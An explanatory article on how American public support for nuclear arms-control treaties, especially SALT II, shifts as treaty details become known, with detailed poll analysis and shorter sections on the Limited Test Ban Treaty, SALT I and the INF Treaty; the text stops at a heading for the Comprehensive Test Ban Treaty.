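# How public support for arms-control treaties changes as their details become known

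## Arms-control treaties and the polls about them

An arms-control treaty is a binding agreement between states that limits the weapons they may build, test, deploy or keep. American pollsters have asked about such agreements since the start of the nuclear age, and they usually find majorities in favour, often very large ones. Respondents are mostly judging the general idea of an agreement. An actual treaty is a long text with numbers, exceptions and inspection rules, and by the time the US Senate votes on it, politicians, officers and scientists have usually argued over it for months. Public support has sometimes held through that debate, but it fell for SALT II, the US-Soviet treaty of 1979 on long-range nuclear weapons. This record is also relevant to newer proposals for AI pauses (temporary halts to the development of more advanced AI systems) and for AI agreements, in which states would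 commit themselves to limit, slow or supervise AI.

### What a treaty does and how the Senate handles one

New START, the last treaty to cap American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, is a typical example. It limited each side to 1,550 strategic warheads and 700 launchers, according to the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank. It also provided for verification, which lets each party check that the others are complying, through inspections, data exchanges and notifications. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. That left the two largest arsenals without limits for the first time in 50 years, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *What Do Americans Love More than Apple Pie?*

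An American president can negotiate and sign a treaty but needs the Senate's consent to ratify it. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) describes the process. The treaty goes first to the Committee on Foreign Relations, which can recommend it, recommend against it, send it on without a recommendation, or take no action. If the committee doesn't act, the treaty stays pending even after that Congress ends, so it can wait for years. On the floor, senators may amend the text by simple majority, though they often skip that stage. They then consider a resolution of ratification, to which they can attach reservations and understandings that affect how the United States interprets the treaty or carries it out. Approval requires two-thirds of the senators present and voting, or 67 if all 100 vote. Even after the Senate consents, the president may decline to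 ratify the treaty, as Arthur Rynearson explained in an interview published by the U.S. Senate.

The two-thirds rule usually means that a president needs votes from the other party. Presidents can avoid the rule by concluding executive agreements, which do not go to the Senate, as the National Archives' *Locating Information on Historical Treaties in U.S. Senate Records* explains, but they have generally chosen treaties for major arms control. Senators can attach new conditions to a treaty during the debate, so polls taken months apart may cover somewhat different terms.

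### Whether public support reaches the senators

Jeong (2020), in *Public Opinion and Senate Treaty Ratification*, looked for a link between public opinion and Senate votes on two treaties: New START, approved in 2010, and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear test explosions and was rejected in 1999. National polls include too few people from each state to measure state opinion directly, so Jeong modelled how answers varied with gender, race, age, education and state characteristics, then used census counts to estimate opinion in each state. Estimated support for New START was above half in every state, ranging from about 57 percent in Arkansas and Oklahoma to about 80 percent in Hawaii and Connecticut.

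Senators from the more supportive states were more likely to vote yes. But once Jeong added a score for how liberal or conservative each senator was, state opinion explained nothing further, and the same happened with the test ban. Jeong concludes that public opinion does influence the votes, but indirectly, because voters elect senators who share their outlook and who then vote accordingly. This is plausible, but the state estimates rest partly on how each state voted for president, so they were bound to track ideology to some degree. The finding also gives little reason to think that a ten-point move in a treaty's support would shift a senator's vote. Some politicians have believed it could. Joe Biden said, "Bingo! That's $200,000 worth of ads," when his colleague Senator William Roth of Delaware, who was up for re-election, voted against the test ban.

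Researchers also disagree about how much public opinion affects policy. *Affluence and influence* (Gilens, 2012) reports the political scientist Alan Monroe's finding that policy matched public preferences better on issues the public thought important. Gilens and Benjamin Page later concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence. Peter Enns disputes this in a published exchange, *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated ...”?* (2026), arguing that Gilens missed policy's response to ordinary people's opinions by analyzing only proposals on which income groups disagreed.

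Graham (1989) gave an unusually definite answer to how much public support is enough. *The Politics of Failure*, a doctoral thesis, compared more than 500 opinion surveys from 1938 to 1988 with government decisions in four attempts at nuclear arms control, from the 1945 plans for international control of atomic energy to SALT II.

| Share in favour | Graham's label | Influence Graham claims for it |
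|---|---|---|
| Under 50% | Plurality | Rarely influences decision-makers |
| 50–59% | Majority | A popular president can defy it, but gives opponents an opening |
| 60–69% | Consensus | Shapes policy even against powerful bureaucratic interests |
| 70–79% | Preponderance | Drives policy and deters opponents from challenging the decision |
| 80% and over | Virtual unanimity | Sweeps all political opposition away |

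Graham's five levels are one scholar's scheme, based on only four cases. He put "consensus" at roughly two-thirds because the Senate needs a two-thirds vote to approve a treaty, but senators may not divide as the public does, and small states have as many senators as large ones. *Toward an Operational Definition of Consensus* quotes Herbert McClosky, who in 1964 required 75 percent and admitted that the figure was arbitrary. Graham also thought that public opinion's influence depended on how well rival activists understood it and how skilfully they campaigned, as well as on percentages.

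Recent events don't fit the top row well. On 8 and 9 January 2026, YouGov polled 1,000 registered voters for ReThink Media and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a group that works to reduce nuclear dangers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Americans Across Party Lines Want the U.S. to Keep Nuclear Limits* reports that 87 percent wanted to accept Russia's offer to keep to the existing limits for at least another year, and that 91 percent wanted a new agreement. Four weeks later, New START expired and no limits replaced it. Opinion at that level may have less influence than Graham thought, or support may have been less firm than the 91 percent figure suggests.

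### What the 91 percent had in view

General support means approving of limiting a weapon or technology by agreement, without a particular text in mind. Treaty support means approving of a specific agreement or its ratification. The 91 percent figure measures general support, combining the 57 percent who wanted further reductions with the 34 percent who wanted to keep current levels. Republicans split almost evenly between the two, 43 percent to 45 percent. A treaty can only do one or the other, though many of those who want cuts would presumably prefer a cap to no agreement.

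People are aware of a treaty if they have heard or read of it, and they know about it if they can correctly state what it does or who its parties are. People overstate how much they know. Graham found four pairs of questions in which pollsters asked whether people knew of a nuclear issue and then asked them to describe it. Between 16 and 37 percent of those who claimed to know could say nothing specific. How much knowledge a poll finds also depends heavily on what it asks. In July 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 77 percent of American adult citizens correctly identified the United States as nuclear-armed, while 33 percent identified France.

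Salience is how much weight people give an issue relative to others, for instance when they vote. In the January poll, 54 percent said they would be more likely to vote for a candidate who favoured a deal with Russia, and 41 percent said it would make no difference. This is weak evidence of salience, because respondents were asked about arms control alone, not alongside issues such as prices or health care. Jeong treats arms control as an issue of low salience.

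These measures can differ widely. Suppose a pollster interviews 1,000 adults about an invented "Bergen Treaty", which caps a new type of missile. Of these, 780 like the idea of limiting such missiles by agreement. Only 300 have heard of the treaty, 80 can say what it caps, and 20 would consider it when they vote. When the pollster asks whether the Senate should approve it, 420 say yes, 180 say no and 400 don't know. General support is 78 percent, but treaty support is 42 percent. Of the 600 people who gave a verdict on the treaty, at least 300 had not heard of it. Some of these people were applying a settled view about missiles. The rest gave non-attitudes, meaning answers from people who held no view before the pollster asked.

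### What a poll can detect

Pollsters question a sample to estimate what the whole population thinks. The margin of error is how far the estimate is likely to be from the true figure because of chance in who was sampled. For a random sample of 1,000 and an evenly divided public, it is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000), or about 3.1 percentage points either way, and 95 samples in 100 would give a result within that margin of the true figure. Published margins are often somewhat larger (the January poll's was 3.7), usually because pollsters weight some respondents more heavily to correct an unbalanced sample.

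Comparing two polls combines the errors of both. If each has a margin of error of 3.5 points, the difference between them has a margin of about 5. Margins are larger for subgroups. A quarter of a 1,000-person sample, roughly what one party might supply, has a margin of about 6 points, and a change between two such groups has a margin of almost 9. CNN asked about New START in November and December 2010, before and after the Republican senator Jon Kyl cast doubt on finishing the treaty that year. Republican support fell from 59 to 50 percent, but Jeong could not distinguish the fall from chance. Polls of that size would also miss a modest effect, so the result does not prove that Republican voters ignored Kyl.

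The margin of error covers only chance variation in who is sampled, not errors from the wording and order of questions, from interviewing, or from who takes part. YouGov, for instance, selects respondents from a panel of volunteers so that they resemble the country's adult citizens. For such reasons, Graham counted opinion as changed only when it had moved by about 10 points and when different questions and polling organisations showed the same pattern.

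The treatment of undecided respondents can change a poll's results. YouGov's *Policy Support* (2026) asked in May about letting the last US-Russian nuclear treaty lapse with no replacement, and 13 percent were in favour, 58 percent were against and 29 percent were unsure. Excluding the unsure raises opposition to 82 percent. In the January poll, the three answers to the question about candidates add up to 101 percent with rounding, which leaves no room for the undecided. This difference may explain some of the gap between 58 percent in May and 87 percent in January, but the questions and the populations also differed.

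Most polling on treaties uses repeated cross-sections, in which the pollster asks a new sample the same question each time. CNN's New START polls did this. This method shows only net change. If support stays at 60 percent, perhaps nobody changed their mind, or perhaps 15 percent of the public stopped supporting the treaty and another 15 percent started. A panel shows these individual changes because it re-interviews the same people. However, some members drop out, and those who stay may start following the subject because they expect more questions.

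Neither design shows directly what caused a change. A survey experiment comes closer because it randomly assigns people different texts or questions, so a difference between the groups' answers that is too large to be chance must come from what they read. However, reading a paragraph on a screen may not affect opinion the way months of public argument would.

### Three reasons why a percentage changes

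People may have changed their minds. People without a view may have acquired one. Or the question may have changed.

Verasight's polling from March 2026 clearly shows how wording can change a result. *Expanding the U.S. nuclear arsenal faces more opposition than support* (2026) reports that 39 percent of adults opposed expanding the arsenal and 28 percent supported it. On the same dates, Verasight also asked a version that began with the statement that many experts expect China to have over 1,000 nuclear weapons by 2030. *More Americans support expanding the nuclear arsenal than oppose it* (2026) reports that 40 percent supported expansion in that version and 32 percent opposed it. If one version had run in March and the other in June, a newspaper could easily have reported a 12-point rise in support for a build-up.

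When undecided people form opinions, support for a treaty can rise by one measure and fall by another. In the Bergen Treaty example, a poll six months later, after hearings and advertisements, finds 480 people in favor, 420 against and 100 who don't know. Every original supporter and opponent may have kept the same view, while 300 of the undecided split 60 for and 240 against. Support has risen from 42 to 48 percent of everyone polled but fallen from 70 to 53 percent of people with an opinion, so each side could accurately claim that opinion had moved its way.

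Real changes of mind are the hardest to establish, because repeated cross-sections interview different people each time and so cannot show whether anyone changed their answer. A panel, which interviews the same people again, can also mislead. Someone who said "favour" in April without having thought about the treaty, and "oppose" in October after following the debate, will appear to have changed their mind. Asking in the first interview whether people had heard of the treaty helps, because those who had not were probably forming a first opinion in October.

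## SALT II: support for arms control held while support for the treaty fell

SALT II has one of the fullest polling records of any arms-control treaty. Graham found 112 surveys between 1972 and 1987 with questions about it or about strategic arms control. In a few of them, the same people answered both a general question and one about the treaty. Throughout 1979, about 70 percent of respondents in those surveys favoured an agreement to limit nuclear weapons. Over the same months, the share opposed to the treaty itself came to equal the share in favour.

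President Jimmy Carter took office in January 1977 wanting deep cuts in nuclear arsenals, but after much difficulty he settled for a more gradual approach, as American Diplomacy's *Jimmy Carter and SALT II* (1996) recounts. An earlier outline had allowed each side 2,400 long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers, including at most 1,320 systems with several separately aimed warheads, according to *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. The final text lowered the overall ceiling to 2,250 and was to last until 1985. It required the Soviet Union to destroy several hundred land-based missiles and the United States to destroy none.

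Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the treaty in Vienna on 18 June 1979, and Carter sent it to the Senate four days later. Time's *Starting the campaign for a new U.S.-Soviet arms pact* reported that Senator Alan Cranston counted 50 senators in favour or leaning that way, 30 against or leaning against, and 20 undecided. On that count, Carter had to win 17 of the 20 undecided senators to reach two-thirds. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan at the end of December. On 3 January 1980 Carter asked the Senate majority leader to delay the debate, and the Senate never voted on the treaty.

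### What the polls found

The table combines three series. The first, Gallup's result for the "informed" public, comes from Platt (1982), in *The Politics of Arms Control and the Strategic Balance*. The second is Gallup's question on whether the Senate should ratify the treaty, which interviewers put only to people who had heard or read of SALT II. The third is a question from NBC News and the Associated Press for people who said they had heard or read enough to have an opinion. The first four columns of figures are percentages of everyone interviewed. For the second series, they are Gallup's published results multiplied by the share of the public that answered.

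| Poll | For | Against | Undecided | Screened out | For, among those who answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gallup, informed** | | | | | |
| March 1979 | 27 | 9 | 9 | 55 | 60 |
| March 1980 | 26 | 26 | 9 | 39 | 43 |
| **Gallup, had heard or read of it** | | | | | |
| March 1979 | 30 | 11 | 18 | 41 | 51 |
| June 1979 | 39 | 21 | 18 | 18 | 48 |
| September–October 1979 | 28 | 28 | 25 | 19 | 34 |
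| March 1980 | 30 | 28 | 19 | 23 | 39 |
| October 1980 | 30 | 25 | 22 | 23 | 39 |
| **NBC/AP, had heard enough** | | | | | |
| March 1979 | 13 | 6 | 2 | 79 | 62 |
| April–May 1979 | 26 | 7 | 3 | 64 | 72 |
| July 1979 | 21 | 17 | 4 | 58 | 50 |
| September 1979 | 20 | 23 | 3 | 54 | 43 |
| October 1979 | 25 | 26 | 5 | 44 | 45 |

Among Gallup's informed public, supporters of SALT II outnumbered opponents by three to one in March 1979 but only equalled them a year later. The ratio fell mainly because opposition grew by 17 points, while approval fell by just one, to 26 percent of the public. Over the same period, the informed share of the public grew by 16 points, from 45 to 61 percent. If that share had stayed at 45 percent and supporters had simply changed sides until the two groups were equal, only 18 percent would have been in favour.

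Platt does not explain what Gallup meant by "informed". Gallup evidently required more than awareness, since 59 percent of the public had heard or read of SALT II in March 1979 and 77 percent a year later. If the two Gallup series come from the same interviews, as their dates suggest, 14 percent of the public in March 1979 had heard of the treaty but did not count as informed. Most of this group had no view of the treaty: roughly 3 percent of the public were in the group and for it, 2 percent against and 9 percent undecided.

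Comparing one March with the next also hides a rise and fall in approval. Between March and June 1979, awareness rose from 59 to 82 percent, approval rose from 30 to 39 percent of the public, and opposition doubled. From June to the end of September, approval dropped by 11 points. Awareness did not grow in that period, so newly aware opponents can't explain the drop. On balance, some supporters must have become opponents or undecided. The June figures need some caution because the published answers add up to only 96 percent, but sampling error would account for a change of only about three points. The NBC/AP series shows a smaller dip, from 26 percent in the spring to 20 in September, and a recovery to 25 in October. The treaty therefore lost supporters that summer, though in the Gallup series the loss mostly cancelled a gain from that spring.

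Each of these polls sampled different people, so they cannot show who changed their minds. Gallup's totals for the informed public, 26 points for the treaty and 26 against, could have resulted from all 16 points of newly informed people joining the opposition while almost nobody else changed sides. They could also have resulted from the newcomers splitting evenly while 9 points of earlier supporters, a third of them, turned against the treaty.

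Polls that asked about candidates showed a similar pattern. In June 1979, CBS News and the *New York Times* found that 48 percent would be more likely to vote for a candidate who supported the treaty and 17 percent would be less likely. In February 1980, a Gallup poll of registered voters for *Newsweek* found that 46 percent would be more likely and 33 percent less likely. Support barely changed while opposition nearly doubled, though the comparison is rough because the populations and wording differed.

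### How 72 percent and 40 percent can both be right

Platt reports that support for the treaty in the NBC/AP polls fell from 72 percent in April 1979 to 50 percent in July and 43 percent in September. Graham puts mass support for the treaty at no more than about 40 percent even at the start. Both sets of figures are sound, but they differ because they are percentages of different totals.

Platt's figure of 72 percent support covers only the roughly one-third of the public who said they had heard or read enough about SALT II to have an opinion, while Graham counted all respondents. In the poll that Platt dates to April, which ran on 30 April and 1 May, 64 percent said they had not heard or read enough. Those in favour made up 26 percent of all respondents, or 72 percent of the remaining 36 percent. The same calculation reproduces Platt's figures for July (21 out of 42) and September (20 out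 of 46).

Platt also started the comparison at the peak. In March the equivalent figure was 62 percent, although only about 340 of the 1,600 people interviewed had heard enough to answer. Among the whole public, support nearly doubled between March and October, from 13 to 25 percent, while opposition more than quadrupled, from 6 to 26 percent.

### Caddell, Harris and the State Department

Pollsters had been arguing since before the signing about how to interpret such numbers. Patrick Caddell, who polled for Carter, wrote memos on SALT in May 1978 and February 1979. He, Louis Harris and Daniel Yankelovich inferred from the large majorities for arms-control talks that the public would strongly support SALT II. In Harris's polls, between 67 and 80 percent of respondents had said they favoured the United States and Russia "coming to a new SALT arms agreement".

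Bernard Roshco and Al Richman, who followed public opinion for the State Department, rejected this reading, as did Bud Roper, president of the Roper Organization. They thought support for negotiating was separate from support for the treaty, and they pointed to polls in which only a plurality favoured SALT II. Roper's question was much more specific than Harris's. It gave the ceiling of 2,250 missiles and bombers and the expiry date, mentioned that the treaty was controversial, and asked whether the Senate should vote for or against it.

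Opponents of the treaty also criticized Harris. *Public Opinion Poll on SALT II*, published by the conservative campaigner Phyllis Schlafly, warned that a pollster could write questions to get the desired answer and then use the result to create a bandwagon. The warning was fair for polls in general and applied equally to those the treaty's opponents commissioned.

People could want arms control and reject SALT II without contradicting themselves. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out in February 1979 that defeating the treaty would not end the SALT talks, so opponents could still hope for a better agreement.

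NBC and the Associated Press asked about both arms control in general and the SALT II treaty in five surveys between March and October 1979. Support for arms control stayed near 70 percent, while support for the treaty was much lower and opposition to it kept growing. Graham concludes that these results proved the State Department's analysts right.

The comparison is a little less straightforward than he suggests, because only people who had heard enough about the treaty could answer the question on it, whereas anyone could answer the general one. Much of the gap in the spring came from people with no opinion on the treaty. Among those who had one, 72 percent favoured it, almost exactly the level of general support, so Caddell could reasonably have expected the rest of the public to divide similarly once they had heard more. By October, though, the group with an opinion had grown from 36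 to 56 percent of the public, and only 45 percent of that group favoured the treaty, which made general support a poor guide to how people would judge SALT II once they considered it.

Harris's own interviews at about the end of September 1979 support the same conclusion. Some 86 percent agreed that it was vital for the two countries to limit nuclear arms, and 58 percent agreed that the treaty Carter had negotiated did not adequately protect American security. At least 44 percent must have agreed with both statements, because the two figures add up to 144 percent. People tend to agree with whatever an interviewer reads out, so neither figure is precise, but many people evidently saw no conflict between the two views.

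The State Department's analysts sent eleven memos on SALT opinion to the White House and other offices between October 1976 and December 1980. According to Graham, Caddell's more comforting interpretation encouraged senior officials to concentrate on the negotiations and put off dealing with the public until the treaty was nearly finished. Graham worked at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency at the time, so he was partly describing his own colleagues.

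### How little people knew

Most respondents knew very little about SALT II. When CBS News and the *New York Times* asked in January 1979 which countries were involved, 23 percent correctly named only the United States and the Soviet Union. The figure rose to 30 percent in June and 38 percent by the beginning of November, after months of Senate hearings and news coverage. In Gallup's surveys of 1979 and 1980, an average of only 6 percent could name an advantage of the treaty even remotely connected with its purpose.

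In March 1979 the Committee on the Present Danger, a group of hawkish former officials and academics that led the campaign against SALT II, commissioned a poll that asked whether statements about the treaty were true. Forty-eight percent said it would require the United States and the Soviet Union to reduce military spending. It would not, and the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the administration's public case for the treaty shows that the administration was planning to raise defence spending. Other statements are less useful as a test of knowledge. For instance, the treaty's supporters and opponents disagreed about whether "full verification" was possible.

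The same poll gave respondents more answers to choose from than the others did. Twenty percent supported the treaty, including 12 percent who found it somewhat disappointing, and 9 percent strongly opposed it. The largest group, 42 percent, wanted more protection for the United States before they would support it, and 30 percent said they did not know enough. A reader could accurately say either that supporters outnumbered strong opponents by more than two to one or that most of the public had withheld its support.

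The treaty was also a low priority for most people. When Harris asked in May 1979 which of ten problems was most important for Congress to act on, 31 percent chose inflation, 20 percent an energy bill and 2 percent a SALT agreement. In the Committee's own poll, 61 percent said that a vote against the treaty by one of their senators would not make much difference to them, while 18 percent said they would be less inclined to support that senator and 14 percent more inclined. Senators therefore had little reason to fear the voters whichever way they voted.

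### Why opposition grew

Charles Kupperman, an analyst for the Committee on the Present Danger, argued that the treaty failed because it was a bad one. Critics objected that it limited American cruise missiles but did not count the Soviet Backfire bomber, and that it left the Soviet Union with its largest missiles. These were serious arguments among specialists, but they do not easily explain the polls. Few members of the public knew the treaty's terms, which did not get worse between May and September. Any influence the terms had on the public must have come mostly through people who knew the details and whom others trusted.

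People needed no technical knowledge to object that the Soviet Union would cheat. In January 1979, when supporters of the treaty still had a clear lead, 58 percent told Harris that Soviet cheating would make even an agreement with inspections worthless, while 85 percent of the same sample called an agreement vital. This distrust became more visible in Gallup's open-ended answers as the debate went on. The share who said that the treaty had no advantages, or none for the United States, rose from 12 percent in March to 19 percent in June and 23 percent in the autumn.

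Platt puts much of the blame on how Carter promoted the treaty. After meetings in late 1977 and early 1978, officials decided to present SALT II as a modest improvement and a step towards a more ambitious SALT III. Platt thinks this drew attention to the treaty's shortcomings and discouraged senators who wanted deeper cuts, including George McGovern and William Proxmire. Nixon, by contrast, had promoted SALT I as vital to the world.

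Officials' statements were more mixed than this. On 11 May 1979 Carter told a group of editors that the vote on the treaty might be the most important that sitting senators would cast. In September the arms-control official Barry Schneider, debating Kupperman in Poughkeepsie, New York, called it "the most important treaty since NATO", according to Vassar's *September 25, 1979* (1979). In *SALT I Revisited* (1979), a conservative critique, the Heritage Foundation complained that Carter was reusing many of Nixon's arguments. Platt accepts that officials used both approaches but believes the modest one dominated until the signing, by which time the treaty had a poor reputation.

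Graham's criticism is different: he argues that the administration's message was too detailed. Speechwriters left the Soviet obligation to destroy missiles near the end of their drafts because experts considered it strategically trivial. Yet public doubts about the treaty were closely connected with doubts about the American negotiators, and pointing out that only the Soviet side had to destroy missiles would have been a simple answer to them. Nobody can now test whether it would have worked. Poor salesmanship is consistent with the polls in one respect, since the treaty had no more supporters in March 1980 than a year before, although many more people had heard of it. It explains less well why people who had newly heard of the treaty opposed it instead of staying undecided.

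Public approval of Carter's work on a SALT agreement also fell. In May 1979, 42 percent rated it positively and 46 percent negatively. By October, 33 percent rated it positively and 60 percent negatively. Carter's declining ratings may have reduced support for the treaty, but people who disliked the treaty would also have rated his work on it lower.

The Committee on the Present Danger had been campaigning since 1976, and its supporters and some scholars credited it with turning the country against SALT and towards higher defence spending. Graham doubts this, because opinion on defence was becoming more hawkish before the Committee existed and did not change any faster once it started work. He credits it instead with connecting the treaty to worries that people already had. Its spokesmen talked less about the clauses of SALT II than about growing Soviet power and the need to rearm, and allied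 groups did the same. A listener could accept these arguments without knowing what the treaty limited. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *The United States and SALT (1979)*, a recorded broadcast with arguments from both sides, the case against the treaty opens with cancelled American weapons and $104 billion of extra Soviet spending. The Heritage Foundation's *SALT II* collects claims that Moscow used arms talks to shift the balance of power in its favour.

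The Committee's March poll suggests how such an argument might work. Interviewers told people that by 1985 Soviet missiles would be ten times as able as American ones to destroy protected military targets. After hearing this, 48 percent were more inclined to oppose the treaty and 18 percent more inclined to support it. But respondents heard no counterargument and the poll had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much the argument changed national opinion. Graham estimates that the Committee might have lowered support by at most 10 points, though he gives no calculation for that limit. The Committee may have gained more from its reputation, because politicians believed its claim to have turned the public against the treaty and no rival group challenged it.

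The hawkish trend is well documented. In July 1978 more people wanted the United States to be as strong as the Soviet Union than wanted it to be stronger. By October 1979 more wanted it to be stronger, by 49 percent to 43. In Gallup's polls the share who thought defence spending was too low rose from 32 percent in 1978 to 51 percent in 1981. Tom W. Smith's survey of the evidence in *The Polls* suggests that as opinion of the Soviet Union worsened, growing minorities began to doubt the value of agreements with it, though most people still favoured them in principle. Because this trend took years, it cannot by itself explain why opposition to the treaty rose from 7 to 23 percent between May and September 1979, but it may explain why opinion moved against the treaty rather than towards it. People who started to pay attention that summer knew few of the terms, and many would have judged the treaty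 by what they already thought of the Soviet Union.

Of the explanations for the treaty's loss of support, Soviet conduct can be tested most directly by comparing dates. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, said that SALT lay "buried in the sands of Ogaden", the region of Ethiopia where Soviet-backed forces fought in 1978. The public was less inclined to link the two. In a Roper poll that year, 46 percent said that discussion of a new agreement should not depend on Soviet actions in Africa, and 35 percent said that it should.

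At the end of August 1979, Americans learned that Soviet combat troops were in Cuba. Opposition to the treaty had already risen from 7 to 17 percent in NBC/AP polls, so the news did not start the rise, though it may have added to it. Polls differed on how much people linked the troops to the treaty. When Harris suggested that the Senate should reject the treaty unless the troops left, 63 percent agreed. When Gallup asked those who had heard of the troops to say in their own words what the United States should do, 2 percent mentioned refusing or delaying SALT.

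The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan came too late to have caused the decline. Gallup found support and opposition nearly even by the end of September 1979, three months before the invasion. In March 1980, more than two months after it, 39 percent of those who had heard of the treaty favoured it and 36 percent opposed it, a slightly better result than in the autumn, when 34 percent were in favour and 35 percent opposed. In January, 71 percent had backed asking the Senate to delay ratification in response to the invasion. Carter still considered the treaty sound, according to the Arms Control Association, and the invasion seems to have affected the treaty's chances in the Senate far more than public support for it.

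Ronald Reagan, who won the presidency in November 1980, wanted to scrap SALT II and negotiate a new agreement. In a Harris poll soon after the election, 64 percent agreed with him. Platt suggests that some of them may have been rallying behind a new president. In another late-1980 poll, 83 percent still said it was vital for the United States and the Soviet Union to limit nuclear arms.

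## Public support for five other nuclear treaties

Between 1963 and 2010 the Senate also approved the Limited Test Ban Treaty, SALT I, the INF Treaty and New START, and rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. All five had more public support than opposition, and none has a recorded fall in support like SALT II's. The evidence is uneven, and the clearest series of identical poll questions from signing to vote is for New START.

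### The Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963

The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty barred the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union from testing nuclear weapons in the air, under water or in space, but allowed underground tests. Pollsters had asked about testing since 1946, and their results seem to vary widely. In April 1957, Gallup asked whether the United States should agree to stop its tests if all other nations, including Russia, did so, and 64 percent said it should. A year later Gallup asked only whether the United States should stop, and 28 percent said it should. The Coalition to Reduce Nuclear Dangers' *American Public Supports Nuclear Weapons Test Ban*, a list of polls from campaigners for a full ban, treats the 28 percent as an exception to a long record of support and notes that the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik between the two polls. The change in Gallup's question is another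 possible explanation for the drop.

Graham sorted the polls of 1946 to 1963 by whether they asked about continuing American tests or about a mutual ban. On average, 60 percent favoured continuing the tests and 67 percent favoured a mutual ban, so many people must have favoured both. In a mid-1950s poll, for example, 80 percent said the United States should not stop its hydrogen-bomb tests and 15 percent said it should. Interviewers then asked the 80 percent about an agreement under which all countries, including Russia, would stop, and 62 percent of them, or about half of the public, thought it a good idea. The 15 percent who already wanted to stop would presumably have accepted a mutual ban too, which brings the total to about 65 percent.

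Graham therefore calls opinion on each question stable, but it was only fairly stable. Even excluding a few oddly worded questions, polls typically differed from their average by about 11 points on the ban and 13 points on testing. With samples of around 1,500 people, chance alone would produce much smaller differences.

In March 1954 an American hydrogen-bomb test in the Pacific contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, and scientists and campaigners spent the rest of the decade warning about radiation. The share of Americans with some real knowledge of fallout rose from 17 percent in 1955 to 56 percent in 1961, the largest gain in knowledge Graham found on any nuclear issue. Even so, support for testing largely held. When the Soviet Union ended a mutual pause in testing in 1961 and President Kennedy decided to resume American tests, 89 percent of Minnesotans backed him.

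One reason is that most people thought of fallout as a future danger. In 1961, 61 percent did not believe the air held enough radiation to be dangerous yet. Another is that they expected the Soviet Union to keep testing. In April 1957, 87 percent of Minnesotans said that if the United States stopped testing first, it could not count on Russia to do the same. Knowing more about radiation gave people no reason to expect otherwise.

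Opinion on testing split sharply by party only once in the surveys Graham analysed. In 1956 Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president, called for an end to large hydrogen-bomb tests without making clear that Moscow would have to stop too. President Eisenhower attacked the idea as one-sided. The split lasted until about six months after the election.

By March 1963, 72 percent of the public had heard about the test-ban talks. On 8 July, Harris (1963) published a national poll in *Test-Ban Pact Has Cautious Support Of 73% of Americans, Poll Shows*. This was a week before the negotiators met in Moscow, and before Kennedy had a treaty to campaign for. The other polls in the table came after the treaty was signed on 5 August.

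| Poll, 1963 | Question | For | Against | Unsure or mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harris, July | A test-ban agreement with the Russians | 73 | 17 | 10 |
| Gallup, August | Should the Senate approve it? (the 77% who had heard of it) | 63 | 17 | 20 |
| Iowa Poll, October | Favour the United States signing it? (Iowa only) | 69 | 13 | 18 |
| University of Michigan, December | A good idea to sign it? (the 73% who had heard of it) | 64 | 17 | 17 |

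The questions and populations differ, so changes in the "for" column mean little. More importantly, opposition stayed between 13 and 17 percent during and after the debate. Other polls that season found more support, which Graham describes as reaching "virtual unanimity", or at least 80 percent on his scale. Kennedy's campaign may well have won people over.

In Harris's July poll, 73 percent favoured a ban, but 26 points of that support were conditional, including 11 percent who would accept a ban if Russia kept its word and 11 percent who would accept one only with inspection. The treaty did not provide for inspections, because it covered only tests that each side could detect from a distance. The conditional supporters could have turned against it on those grounds, but later polls suggest that few did.

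Senators' views changed as little as the public's. NZPA-Reuter's *Test Ban Treaty* reported on 29 July that officials expected 80 to 83 votes in favour, with about 20 senators opposed, including Barry Goldwater. The Foreign Relations Committee approved the treaty by 16 to 1, although Time noted that several senators in the majority had reserved the right to change their minds. Eisenhower and the Joint Chiefs of Staff supported it. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September. In *Statement by the President Following the Senate Vote*, Kennedy (1963) took the result as evidence of wide public support.

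Kennedy learned of that support late. According to Graham, when Kennedy settled for a limited treaty, neither his pollster nor his security staff realised that the public would back a mutual test ban but oppose a one-sided halt. Some of his advisers believed he later regretted not negotiating a ban on all tests. A private count in May had put such a ban ten votes short in the Senate, so better polling might not have changed the outcome.

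### SALT I and the INF Treaty

SALT I consisted of a treaty limiting each side's defences against missiles and a five-year agreement on offensive missiles. The Senate approved the treaty by 88 votes to 2 in August 1972, ten weeks after President Nixon signed it. In June 1971 only 29 percent of Americans had heard or read anything about the SALT talks.

Limiting anti-missile systems was a popular idea. In a September 1970 Harris poll, 69 percent favoured an agreement with Russia to limit them and 16 percent were opposed. In June 1973, a year after SALT I was signed, 73 percent favoured limiting them further and 10 percent were opposed. These polls measured general support, so they show only that the idea was no less popular once a treaty existed. Nixon's strongest supporters opposed SALT I at first but later came to support it.

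In a Harris poll in December 1968, 60 percent of Americans said the country ought to build up its anti-missile defences, and 86 percent wanted Nixon to try for an arms-control settlement with the Russians. As with nuclear testing, most people wanted to keep pace with the Soviet Union and also wanted both countries to stop.

The INF Treaty, which President Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, eliminated both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Senate approved it by 93 votes to 5 in May 1988. Gallup (2013) reviewed earlier polls and found that support for nuclear reductions agreed with Moscow was typically above 70 percent across many question wordings. This suggests that the INF Treaty was popular, but the figure is too general to show whether support changed between the signing and the vote. Whatever support the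 treaty had did not rest on long-standing trust, since in November 1985 only 24 percent of respondents told the *Los Angeles Times* that they would trust the Soviet Union to keep its side of a nuclear agreement, while 66 percent would not.

### The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1999

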